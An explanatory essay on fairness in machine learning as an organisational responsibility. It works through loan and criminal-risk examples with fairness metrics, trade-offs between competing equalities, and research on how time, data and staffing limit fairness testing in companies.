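# Fairness in machine learning as an organisational responsibility

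## What a fairness intervention is and what the organisational claim says

Fairness in machine learning is a field of research and industry practice concerned with systems that treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. A machine learning model is a program that finds patterns in past records and uses them to predict something about a new case. Banks use such models to decide who gets credit, and employers use them to sort job applications. A *fairness intervention* is any step to find, reduce or prevent unjustified differences in how a system treats groups. It can be a change to the model's mathematics or a new rule about who must approve a model before release.

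Much of the early research was on the mathematics. Newer work looks at the organisation around the model, including whether the team has time to test it and whether a manager will hold back a product that fails the test. This work leads easily to the claim that the organisation should answer for an unfair system. Whether it should is a separate question from whether it influenced the system.

### One loan model, from target to monitoring

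Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, divide model building into stages and name six sources of harm that arise in the process. Their scheme closely fits the case of a lender that wants a model to approve or refuse loan applications.

The lender starts by choosing what to predict. Nobody can record "creditworthiness" directly, so the team picks a stand-in, such as a missed payment within two years. Suresh and Guttag call it measurement bias when the stand-in tracks creditworthiness less well for some groups than for others. The risk is clear when the stand-in is a human judgement, because a model trained on loan officers' decisions will tend to reproduce them, including any prejudice. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that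 Earnest Operations had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions.

Data can also make a model unfair. A lender's repayment records cover only the people it approved in the past. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) cites earlier work arguing that this skewed sample leads models to misjudge some groups and perpetuates past unfairness. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, even a perfectly drawn sample contains few examples of it, and predictions for its members will be less reliable (representation bias). Even complete and accurate records can lead to unwelcome results. If low wages have made one group default more often, an accurate model will refuse that group more often (historical bias).

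The remedy depends on which of these is at work. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector fails more often on women. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague's model underrates female job candidates. He also collects more examples of women, but nothing changes, because his labels are human ratings and the new ones are biased in the same way as the old.

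The team must also decide which facts about an applicant the model may use. Leaving out race or sex may not be enough, because other facts can stand in for them. Earnest used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which according to the Attorney General's Office penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2020) describes Amazon's abandoned recruitment model, which marked down graduates of all-women's colleges after training on ten years of résumés, mostly from men.

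In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the past records as closely as possible. Ordinary training adds up errors across everybody, so mistakes about a small group add little to the total. A single model may also treat groups alike when the same fact means different things for each. For example, an irregular income might signal risk in an office worker but very little in a seasonal one. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias. Testing on fresh records should catch such problems, but only if the test set contains enough people from each group and somebody breaks the results down by group. Morse and colleagues remark that overall accuracy reveals almost nothing about fairness. The Massachusetts allegations included a failure to test for *disparate impact*, the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others, whatever the intent,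 and that the lender cannot justify by business need.

The finished model scores each applicant, and the lender approves those who score above a cutoff it sets. More problems can arise after the lender releases the model. Staff may use the score for a purpose it was not built for. *ECHO* (2025), a recent restatement of these categories, gives the example of a tool that moves from assisting a human decision to making it. The applicants may also change, which is why Morse and colleagues include human oversight and reassessment after release in their framework.

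Few of these steps are purely technical. Engineers may fit the model, but other people often choose the target, pay for the data and decide whether anyone looks at the results a year later.

### Three numbers

A *fairness metric* is a number that compares a system's results across groups. Suppose that 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan, and the model produces these results:

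| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved and would repay | 640 | 420 |
| Approved and would default | 60 | 70 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 49% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 30% |

The *approval rate* is the share of all applicants whom the lender approves. The *adverse impact ratio* is the approval rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured group, here 49 ÷ 70 = 0.70. The *false negative rate* is the share of people who would repay whom the lender refuses, which is 20% in group A (160 of 800) and 30% in group B (180 of 600). So part of the gap in approvals reflects a real difference in repayment, and part arises because the lender refuses good borrowers in group B more often than those in group A.

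The same pattern appears in real US credit-score records analysed in *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021), where Black applicants who repaid tended to have lower scores than white applicants who repaid. A lender that uses a single cutoff for everyone therefore rejects a larger share of creditworthy Black applicants than of creditworthy white applicants.

US lenders routinely use the adverse impact ratio, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. People often judge the ratio against a benchmark of 0.8. That figure comes from federal hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), although Kozodoi and colleagues attribute it to credit law. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts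 as evidence of adverse impact. The benchmark's standing is now doubtful even in hiring, because the US Justice Department has concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

In practice, a lender has to estimate its false negative rate, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

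### Changing the data, the training or the cutoff

Technical corrections act at one of three points. *Pre-processing* changes the data before training, for instance by giving more weight to records of good borrowers from the disadvantaged group. *In-processing* changes the training objective. The algorithm still minimises prediction errors, but the team adds a penalty or a limit on the gap between groups. *Post-processing* keeps the model unchanged and changes how the lender uses its scores, usually by moving the cutoff.

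Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out an influential version of the cutoff method. Their criterion, *equal opportunity*, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. In symbols, with Y = 1 for a person who would repay, Ŷ = 1 for an approval and A for the group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

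This amounts to equal false negative rates. In the example above, the lender could lower the cutoff for group B to approve another 100 people, of whom, say, 60 would repay and 40 would default. Group B's false negative rate would fall to 120 in 600, or 20%, the same as group A's. Its approval rate would rise to 59% and the adverse impact ratio to 0.84. The approval rates would still differ, and the lender would have 40 more bad loans.

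Each method has different practical consequences for the firm. Kozodoi and colleagues note that in-processing needs full access to the training process, and that in a regulated business a changed risk model may need new approval. A firm can move the cutoff on any set of scores, including those from a model it did not build, but this is often less effective and can reduce accuracy considerably. It also means applying different cutoffs to different groups, and US lenders are wary of any use of race in credit decisions. Across seven credit datasets, Kozodoi and colleagues found that in-processing balanced profit and fairness well, and that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost.

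A fairness correction can disadvantage applicants as well as the lender, because it can satisfy its metric and still leave the group it was meant to protect with fewer loans. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a correction that equalises two quantities across Black and white applicants: the share of approved people who repay, and the share of refused people who would have repaid. On US credit scores, accuracy dropped only from 0.8819 to 0.8676. Among Black applicants, the share of approved people who repay rose from 79% to 91%, and the share of refused people who would have repaid rose from 13% to 23%. Since the group's overall repayment rate is fixed, these figures imply that the corrected rule approves fewer Black applicants than the original, by roughly 15 percentage points.

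A *fairness toolkit* is software that calculates fairness metrics and applies standard corrections. IBM's AI Fairness 360 (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) offered more than 71 metrics and nine correction algorithms, covering all three points of intervention. A user loads a dataset, marks the protected attribute and the favourable outcome, and can then measure the gap between groups, apply a correction and measure again. The user chooses the metric because, as Bellamy and colleagues say, no single metric suits every context. *OxonFair* (2024), which introduces a later toolkit, repeats a warning from earlier research that careless use can serve as a flawed certificate of fairness and create false confidence.

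### From toolkits to their users

Around 2018 the main worry was that good methods were stuck in academic papers. Bellamy and colleagues built AI Fairness 360 to move research algorithms into industrial use. Similar packages appeared at about the same time, including Aequitas, which audits a model's results by group, and Themis-ML, which also corrects them. Within a year, some researchers had turned their attention to the people who would use these tools. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) objected that the early design of such tools often seemed to follow the available algorithms more than real needs. A conference tutorial, *Assessing the intersection of organizational structure and FAT\* efforts within industry* (2020), went further and focused on organisational culture and structure, drawing on preliminary interviews inside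 large AI companies.

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, asked industry practitioners to build a model for allocating tutoring to school pupils and to try two toolkits on it while thinking aloud. Eleven finished. Some misused the toolkits, which the researchers attributed largely to the limited time that organisations allow for fairness work. Eleven people on an artificial task cannot show how common the problem is, but the explanation matters because it traces a technical error to working conditions rather than to the software. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, counted two such studies in 2019 and 49 in 2024.

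### The causal claim and the normative claim

Two different claims come out of this research, and writers can easily slide from one to the other.

The *causal claim* is that resources, culture and management support affect whether teams achieve fair outcomes. It implies that if the same engineers had the same toolkit but more time, or a manager willing to delay a launch, the system they released would have smaller unjustified gaps between groups. Interviews and experiments can provide evidence for or against this, but they need to examine the released system as well as the team's testing. A well-funded team may run every available test and then release the model unchanged, so the extra support increases testing without making outcomes fairer.

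The *normative claim* is that the organisation should therefore answer for those outcomes, which might mean paying compensation, repairing the system, or at least explaining what went wrong.

The first claim can be true without the second because more parties influence an outcome than are responsible for it. Black and colleagues explain that US fair lending law binds institutions that lend directly to consumers but not the vendors of credit scores, although a vendor's score may help decide whether an applicant gets the loan. Anyone who thinks the law is mistaken needs an argument about what vendors owe applicants, because showing that their scores matter is not enough.

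A lender's choices may have contributed to an unfair gap in results, but to hold the lender responsible, one must also show that it knew or should have known of the gap, that it could have reduced the gap with effort and expense that could fairly be expected of it, and that the burden belongs with it rather than with, say, the vendor or an employee who hid a test result. Suppose a lender has six staff and none of them can run a fairness test. People can agree that this lack of resources helped cause the unfair model and still disagree about whether the lender is responsible. Some will excuse it because it lacked the resources, while others will reply that a firm too small to test its model should not use one to grant loans.

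Legal duties can also change while influence stays the same. After Black and colleagues had finished their interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator of lenders, removed disparate impact liability from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender's budgets and cutoffs still affect applicants as they did before. Lenders' legal duties have changed only in part, because courts have consistently read the Act itself as forbidding disparate impact.

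Responsibility does not require proof of the causal claim. Under its settlement, Earnest agreed to drop the college default variable, set up a detailed governance structure for its use of AI and report regularly to the Attorney General's Office. The allegations concerned what the company did and failed to do, and nobody had to show that better-supported engineers would have built a fairer model. The causal evidence is relevant to the premise about cost and ability, because it can help to show whether an organisation had the means to do better.

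## Decisions that technical methods leave open

A fairness toolkit can calculate a metric and apply a correction, but somebody must first decide what the model should predict and which metric to use, and later what to do with the scores. Many researchers therefore describe machine learning as *sociotechnical*, meaning that the software, the people who build and use it, and their institutions form one system. Much of the case for treating fairness as an organisational matter starts from the fact that mathematics leaves some decisions open. That is fairly easy to show, but it is harder to show that an organisation's leaders must make those decisions.

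### Five traps

Computer scientists often describe a program by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it, a habit they call abstraction. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argued that abstraction misleads people who work on fairness, and named five traps. Many of its examples come from US criminal courts, where a model estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime if released before trial.

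The *framing trap* is the mistake of modelling only part of the system that produces an outcome. A developer may guarantee that a risk score keeps racial disparity below some limit, but a judge decides who goes to jail. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 20% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges overrule half of those recommendations in group A and a tenth in group B, and otherwise follow the tool, they detain 10% of group A and 18% of group B, even though the score stays within the guaranteed limit.

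Programmers also value code that they can reuse anywhere, which leads to the *portability trap*. The same algorithm can sort defendants, borrowers and job candidates, because each task is a yes-or-no prediction. Researchers have likewise designed fairness corrections as modules that attach to any model, although what counts as fair can differ even between two court districts. Selbst and colleagues compare this with French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people there paid for electricity.

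The *formalism trap* is to mistake a formula for the social idea behind it. In US employment law, an adverse impact ratio below 0.8 has been only the first step in establishing disparate impact, though it can be mistaken for the definition. An employer that shows business need can still lose if the plaintiff identifies an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to use. Two employers with the same ratio can therefore be in different legal positions.

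A new tool can change how people around it behave, and designers who overlook this fall into the *ripple effect trap*. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion on their role. When courts use risk scores in sentencing, judges may give more weight to keeping dangerous people locked up than to rehabilitation, because the scores measure only how dangerous a person is.

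A team that starts from the technology may never ask whether to build it, a mistake known as the *solutionism trap*. Selbst and colleagues suggest that missing a court hearing may often be a sign of poverty. If so, a court might achieve more by helping defendants attend than by predicting who will be absent.

Selbst and colleagues use examples and earlier studies of technology to show how a mathematically sound correction can fail in use, but they did not measure how often that happens.

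### Choosing what to predict

Some US universities use models to work out how small a discount will persuade each applicant to enrol. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, quote a calculation of what this can earn. In it, a university takes a $20,000 scholarship that would have paid one poor student's full tuition and splits it into four discounts for richer students who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, gaining $240,000 over four years. The model may predict perfectly, leaving no error for a fairness correction to remove. If the practice is unfair, the unfairness comes from the university's choice of what to predict.

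*Problem formulation* means turning a practical aim into something a model can predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides it into three choices: the target, the inputs, and the people the model makes predictions about. A school concerned about pupils dropping out could make predictions for seventh-graders or eleventh-graders. The earlier prediction leaves more time to help but relies on a shorter record of each pupil.

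Passi and Barocas explain how the choice of target can make a model unfair. An employer that defines a good employee as one with high sales may have picked a quality that is unevenly spread across groups, when another target would have served the business equally well with a smaller gap between groups. A target may also be harder to predict for some groups, so the model makes more mistakes about them. Measurement bias can also arise, for example when arrests are used to measure crime. This bias is especially hard to detect because, if the test records contain the same distortion as the training records, the model looks accurate and a fairness metric calculated from those records will not reveal the fault.

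To see how companies make these choices, one of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large US company they call DataVector. They describe a project at its subsidiary CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car and sells these "leads" to dealers. CarCorp wanted to improve its leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

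The business team first defined a good lead as a person whom a particular dealer would finance, so a model would have to match people to dealers. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, however, so the data scientists could not train one. The teams turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because US law barred it from getting exact scores without each person's consent. Business analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances with dealers, and a good lead came to mean anyone above 500. Many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, on both sides of that line, and the best models separated them little better than chance. The team decided against buying more data, and two months later the company halted the project.

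Nobody in this account set out to decide what was fair, yet each new definition changed who could benefit. A person with a score of 480 could be a good lead for a lenient dealer under the first definition, but was a poor lead for every dealer under the last. The definition changed because CarCorp wanted to keep its clients and had to use the data it could get. Passi and Barocas saw similar negotiations in the company's other projects, but the evidence all comes from one firm. CarCorp never finished the model, so nobody can say whether it would have treated any group unfairly.

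More recent interviews suggest that the pattern extends beyond that company. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, who typically built their targets from records they already had. They were often flexible about whether a target captured the intended idea, but stricter about whether a model could predict it. One went ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a common performance scale where 0.5 means guessing. Another set out to predict complications of diabetes, found that heart problems were hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was closely tied to the available measurements. That project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist would have been more cautious in a clinic. The study did not measure fairness, but its findings suggest how an unfair target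 could survive, since a team may discard a better measure because it is harder to predict.

### Two equalities that conflict

Once a team has agreed on a target, it must still choose a fairness metric, and it often cannot satisfy two reasonable metrics at once. A well-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a score used in US courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that the score's error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was equally accurate for both groups.

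Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) how both sides could have a point. Her argument uses this identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the loan example a "positive" was an approval. Here it is a high-risk label, and the symbols have these meanings:

- p is the *base rate*, the share of a group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV is the *positive predictive value*, the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
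- FNR is the *false negative rate*, the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- FPR is the *false positive rate*, the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool labels high risk.

The identity follows from counting the people labelled high risk. The tool correctly labels a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group as high risk. For every correct high-risk label, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that the tool wrongly labels high risk. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

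Now suppose that half of group A and a quarter of group B reoffend, and that the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 400 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk and do not reoffend | 100 | 50 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
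| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 6.7% (50 of 750) |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely to get the label.

The team could equalise the false positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. It could raise group B's rate to 20% by wrongly labelling another 100 people, and a high-risk label in group B would then be right only 57% of the time. Or it could lower group A's rate to 6.7% and keep the label equally reliable in both groups, but the tool would then miss 73% of group A's reoffenders. Someone has to decide which equality matters more, because a program can only calculate the results of each option.

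Better prediction makes the conflict less serious. If the PPV were 0.95 and the FNR 0.05 in both groups, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.7%, and the gap would shrink from about 13 percentage points to about 3. The ratio would still be three to one, because it depends only on the base rates.

The lender in the earlier example faced a similar conflict. Lowering group B's cutoff equalised the false negative rates, but it also reduced the share of approved borrowers in group B who would repay from 86% to 81%, further below group A's 91%.

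Selbst and colleagues argue that the choice of fairness measure depends on the setting. In hiring, wrongly screening out a candidate ends her chances, while wrongly letting her through takes only a little interview time. They suggest that equal false positive rates may matter most in criminal justice, because a false positive can keep a person locked up.

The base rate also depends on the team's earlier choice of target. If the team uses arrests as a proxy for reoffending, and officers arrest people in group A more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 50% and 25% reflects policing. A different target would change p, and therefore the size of the conflict.

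### What makes a task doable

A team may know which target and metric it wants and still be unable to use them. In *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) use two ideas from the sociology of science to explain why. *Articulation work* is the planning, coordinating and adjusting that allows other work to happen. A task has *doability* when three levels fit together: the experiment, the workplace around it, and the wider social world of clients, funders, regulators and professional colleagues. The sociologist Joan Fujimura developed this account from her research on cancer laboratories.

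The lender's cutoff correction shows how the levels differ. At the level of the experiment, an analyst can calculate new cutoffs on her own. To put them into use, she needs her workplace to supply data on applicants' groups and to let someone change the live system. Beyond the firm, regulators and courts must also accept different cutoffs for different groups, and it is doubtful that they would in US lending.

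Fahimi and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe during 2022, most of them connected with one EU-funded project. One had worked with a bank on a fair credit model. In theory the researchers could have built separate models to predict default within six months, a year and so on, and let staff pick the relevant one, but the bank could not afford to build and maintain them all. Other interviewees wanted to study the people who would use their systems but had little time, and one recruited colleagues to stand in for the users.

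Datasets and metrics caused less trouble because they suited the researchers' existing skills and the journals and conferences where they published. Partner companies could also ask for a metric by name. Fahimi and colleagues conclude that computer scientists keep to technical versions of fairness largely because these are easier to carry out. This might also explain why a company would run a standard test without reconsidering the choice of target, though the interviewees were academics describing their own past projects.

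With hindsight, one can describe almost any failure as poor alignment, which weakens the idea of doability. The idea is most informative when someone can name the level that failed, as with the bank's budget.

### Searching a whole hiring process

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) takes a method that safety engineers use to find hazards throughout a system before anyone gets hurt, and adapts it to look for unfairness. The analysts tried it on recruitment at an international machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a Swiss university school with about 150. They mapped each hiring process with help from people who ran it. At each step, they asked how unfair treatment could arise and which later decision it would affect. They then rated each hazard by impact and likelihood and proposed a change to the process.

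They identified 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school, affecting about 27% and 17% of the elements in the two processes. Only four of the 29 involved generative AI. One was that a candidate might prepare with the same language model that the interviewers had used to write their questions. Most of the others came from people and procedures. A fairness toolkit applied to a model would not detect hazards such as managers appointing an internal candidate without comparing anyone else, tired reviewers judging some applications differently, or senior members dominating a selection committee.

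People reviewed the applications in both organisations, so the small share of AI hazards is weak evidence about firms that score candidates automatically. The lists also depend on who draws them up. The two analysts worked separately and had only 7 of the manufacturer's 15 hazards and 6 of the school's 14 in common. Each of the other hazards came from one analyst, and the two agreed on it in discussion.

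Three human resources practitioners reviewed the results and considered most of the hazards realistic. At the school, they rejected the analysts' wording of one hazard, which stated that nobody was responsible for overseeing the process, because somebody already was. The manufacturer's representative agreed that the format of a CV could sway reviewers, but refused to introduce a standard application form because it would make recruitment less personal. So an organisation can accept that a hazard is real and still have to decide whether the remedy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Broccia and colleagues did not compare hiring outcomes between groups or test whether their proposals would make hiring fairer.

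### Technical failures and the question of who decides

Some unfair results come from poor measurement rather than organisational failure, and better measurement will reduce them. If a lender's records understate the income of people with several jobs, more accurate records will help those applicants, whatever the firm's culture.

Corrections can also fail when the data change. Suppose a lender sets its cutoffs so that the false negative rates of two groups match among last year's applicants. If this year's applicants in group B are younger and have shorter credit histories, the same cutoffs may refuse more of the good borrowers among them. Selbst and colleagues accept that statistical methods for adapting a model to a new population help to a limited degree. These methods treat a new setting as a change in the statistical pattern of inputs and outcomes, so they can deal with younger applicants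 but not with a change in what people consider a fair reason for refusal.

Technical work can also inform the decisions it leaves open. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* suggests testing models for bias across several possible targets before choosing one. The team would still have to choose, but it would know more about the consequences.

A legislature, a regulator, the engineers or the people whom the system affects could settle an open decision instead of senior management. Selbst and colleagues worry that researchers in their own field may become "accidental kingmakers" who favour the groups they happen to know. They want communities to be able to define their own norms, which is a reason not to leave the decision to either engineers or executives. Executives' authority over a project gives them no special insight into which false positive rate is fair.

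People close to the work sometimes handle such choices well. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues led a team that built an essay-marking tool. The team adopted the most prominent metric in the literature and found that the resulting model almost never gave the top mark. Some students made 30 or more attempts to get it. The team then switched to a metric that gave students some chance of full marks.

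The relevant system may also be larger than any one organisation. In the courtroom example, the vendor controls the score, but the judge decides whether to detain the defendant. Calling the outcome sociotechnical does not settle which of them should change what they do.

A defender of the sociotechnical view can reply that technical remedies often need somebody's permission or money. The data scientists at CarCorp knew they were missing data on dealers' decisions and told the business team to invest in collecting it. Dealers had little reason to share this data, so fixing the technical problem of measurement depended on a commercial incentive outside the data scientists' control.

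Sometimes an organisation makes the important decision before any engineer joins the project. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) examines the documents in which UWV, the Dutch public employment service, invited companies to build a system for matching jobseekers' skills to work. UWV gave detailed requirements for privacy and security, but it set no minimum standard of performance, did not ask for results broken down by group, specified no way for jobseekers to complain about the system, and did not mention anti-discrimination law. A supplier could meet every requirement and still deliver a system that worked worse for some jobseekers. Its engineers could test for this, but the contract would not require them to. The system did not yet exist, so the study found gaps in the specification, not actual harm, and UWV may have had a complaints procedure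 outside these documents.

The reply is strong for decisions of this kind, because an engineer cannot usually rewrite a contract, pay for new data or set the firm's performance tolerance (the accuracy or profit it will give up for a fairer model). It is weak for the essay-marking metric, which the team could change on its own. If people call every technical fault organisational because an organisation employs the engineers, the claim can never be wrong and does not help anyone find the fault. It is more useful to ask whether the same team would have avoided the failure with more time, money or authority.

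## How time, staff and data limit what teams can find

To check whether a model treats two groups unequally, a team needs to know which group each person belongs to and what the right decision about that person would have been. It also needs enough such cases in both groups, and someone with time to compare them. Money can buy most of this, but not always before the release date. Without these resources, a team usually gets no result, or one too imprecise to act on, and releases the model with any gap still in it. A team that does find a gap may still lack the resources to close it.

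### What product teams lacked in 2019

Holstein and colleagues gave the first systematic account of these shortages, based on interviews with 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at ten large companies and a survey of 267 people in the industry. Researchers at the time mostly took the training data as fixed and tried to correct the model, whereas practitioners more often wanted to change the data. Collecting more training data was the most common remedy, reported by 73% of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem.

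A team can do this only if it has some control over what data it receives, and about 65% of respondents said that theirs did. Even then, the right data could be expensive. One engineer working on software that marks school essays needed more high-scoring essays by African American students. These were rare in what the data collection team supplied, and finding more meant paying people to mark essays without knowing in advance which were good.

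Some teams lacked the knowledge to fix a problem. Customers complained that an image captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major celebrities from others. More photographs would have helped, but nobody on the team knew what all these people looked like. A developer on the system said the team often estimated wrongly how much data a fix needed, and could take two weeks to find out. About two-thirds of survey respondents said that help with such estimates would be very useful.

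Teams also tested on a small scale. One researcher who worked on chatbots could recruit only eight or ten people at a time for user studies, too few to represent everyone who would use the product. About half of the survey respondents agreed strongly that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release. Many interviewees worked on fairness in their own time, and only 21% of respondents said their team gave it a lot of priority.

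Holstein and colleagues recruited partly from teams whose products had attracted bad press, so they probably reached people who cared more about fairness than most. Their findings are good evidence of what stops a motivated team, but weaker evidence that a larger budget would help an indifferent one.

### A tenth of the working week

Teams at very rich companies also run short of time. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) studied engineers who build recommender systems, the software that chooses which products, videos or posts each user sees. They interviewed 11 people over three weeks in 2022 at seven companies that each served more than a billion customers a year.

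The engineers described a similar sequence of work. They first asked a data team for records and a legal team for permission to use them. Next they built the model, which took more than half of their time, and checked it on past data. During these stages they guessed where unfairness might arise and wrote their own metrics to look for it. Published metrics rarely fitted their systems, and one engineer had little time to read the research. Half of the engineers had trouble reusing colleagues' metrics from earlier projects because nobody had documented them properly. By the end of a typical project, they had written more than five new metrics.

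All 11 participants spent 10% of their time or less on fairness. Most told Yan and colleagues that more time could help but that they were neutral about having it. One wished for more but thought the split made sense because the organisation gained more from working on metrics it considered important. Another said that the harm done by a former employer's platform had not been bad enough to justify spending half the team's time on it.

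These answers are hard to explain if engineers know what to do and lack only time. If a manager doubled the time allowed, some engineers might well spend the extra hours on the numbers the company watches most closely. The engineers may also have answered neutrally because of what they have learned to expect. Either way, the study is better evidence that little time goes to fairness than that more time would make the systems fairer.

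The fairness team usually joined late, when the model was already in live testing and the engineers were on call to keep it running. Most engineers could decide for themselves whether to act on the team's advice. One engineer would normally remove a single input on request, but wanted a broader discussion before doing anything that took much work. Some of the advice referred to designs that the engineers had since changed, and some used terms they did not know. One engineer said the two groups could have worked together more closely if the fairness team had joined earlier.

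The same engineers praised their legal teams, who came in at the start, gave a clear yes or no and explained the risks. Part of the contrast probably comes from the questions each team answers. A lawyer can often say whether the company may use a certain record, but it is harder to settle whether a feed is fair to small sellers. Yan and colleagues doubt that fairness rules can ever be as rigid as legal ones and still work. But a company can involve its fairness team from the start without first agreeing on a definition of fairness.

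The study is limited because the interviewees were volunteers, who were probably more interested in fairness than their colleagues. Yan and colleagues also did not speak to anyone from a fairness or legal team, or measure whether earlier advice led to smaller gaps between groups.

### How many applicants a test needs

One recommender engineer said it was impossible to look through thousands of groups, and that most of the training data was too sparse to compare them. Testing even one small group can take a lot of resources.

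Suppose an employer uses a model to sort job applications. The model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in the larger group and 25% in the smaller one. The employer does not know this, and wants a test that would detect such a gap four times out of five (80% *power*). If there were no gap, the test should raise a false alarm only one time in 20 (5% *significance*). A standard formula gives the number of qualified people that it needs from the smaller group:

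n₂ = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₂(1 − p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁)/k] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.25, and k is the ratio of qualified people from the larger group to qualified people from the smaller group in the test. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for 5% significance and 80% power. The expression in square brackets represents the chance variation in the two rates. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

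Now suppose that the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants and that a fifth of each group is qualified. If the employer draws applicants at random, k is 19:

n₂ = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.0084) / 0.0025 ≈ 614

To find 614 qualified people in the smaller group, the employer must assess about 3,070 of its members. Since they are only one in 20 of those drawn, it must assess about 61,000 applicants altogether. If it knows who belongs to which group, it can draw the same number from each, so that k is 1:

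| | Random draw | Equal draw |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people needed, smaller group | 614 | 1,090 |
| Qualified people needed, larger group | about 11,700 | 1,090 |
| Applicants to assess | about 61,000 | about 10,900 |
| Staff time at ten minutes each | 5.7 years | 1 year |

The last row is based on a working year of 1,800 hours. Staff have to assess every applicant in the sample because they cannot tell from the model's decision who was qualified. Knowing the groups in advance cuts this work by more than four-fifths.

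The equal draw still needs 5,450 people from the smaller group, so the employer must have about 109,000 applications. A firm with only 10,000 would have about 100 qualified applicants in the smaller group. Even if it assessed everyone, it would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the gap, and it could reliably find only gaps of about 13 percentage points or more. It could truthfully report that it had found no significant difference, but an applicant would learn very little from the report.

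### Permission to know who is in which group

Some fairness tests are open only to employers that may record applicants' groups and use the records for testing. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations, most of them technology companies, about how they obtained demographic data. Almost all described access as a significant barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data had users' gender and age, but few practitioners had access to data on race outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, so most did not test for racial bias.

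Privacy law was one reason teams lacked the demographic data they needed to test for bias. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives race special protection that it does not give gender or age. Many American companies also followed its principle of collecting no more data than they need. Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator indicates that the GDPR does not necessarily forbid collecting data on race to detect bias. But the regulation gave cautious lawyers stronger grounds to object, and many practitioners' requests failed when the test required new data.

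Companies also feared what they might find, because a gap they measured and left open could become evidence in a lawsuit against them. In industries with no clear rules on discrimination, it could seem safer not to look. Others worried about publicity, since users who already distrusted a company with their data might react badly if it asked for their race. Some companies decided that better data would cost too much or take too long to get. Fairness staff often had to justify the expense by predicting an improvement in a business target, and if they failed, the company might drop the work.

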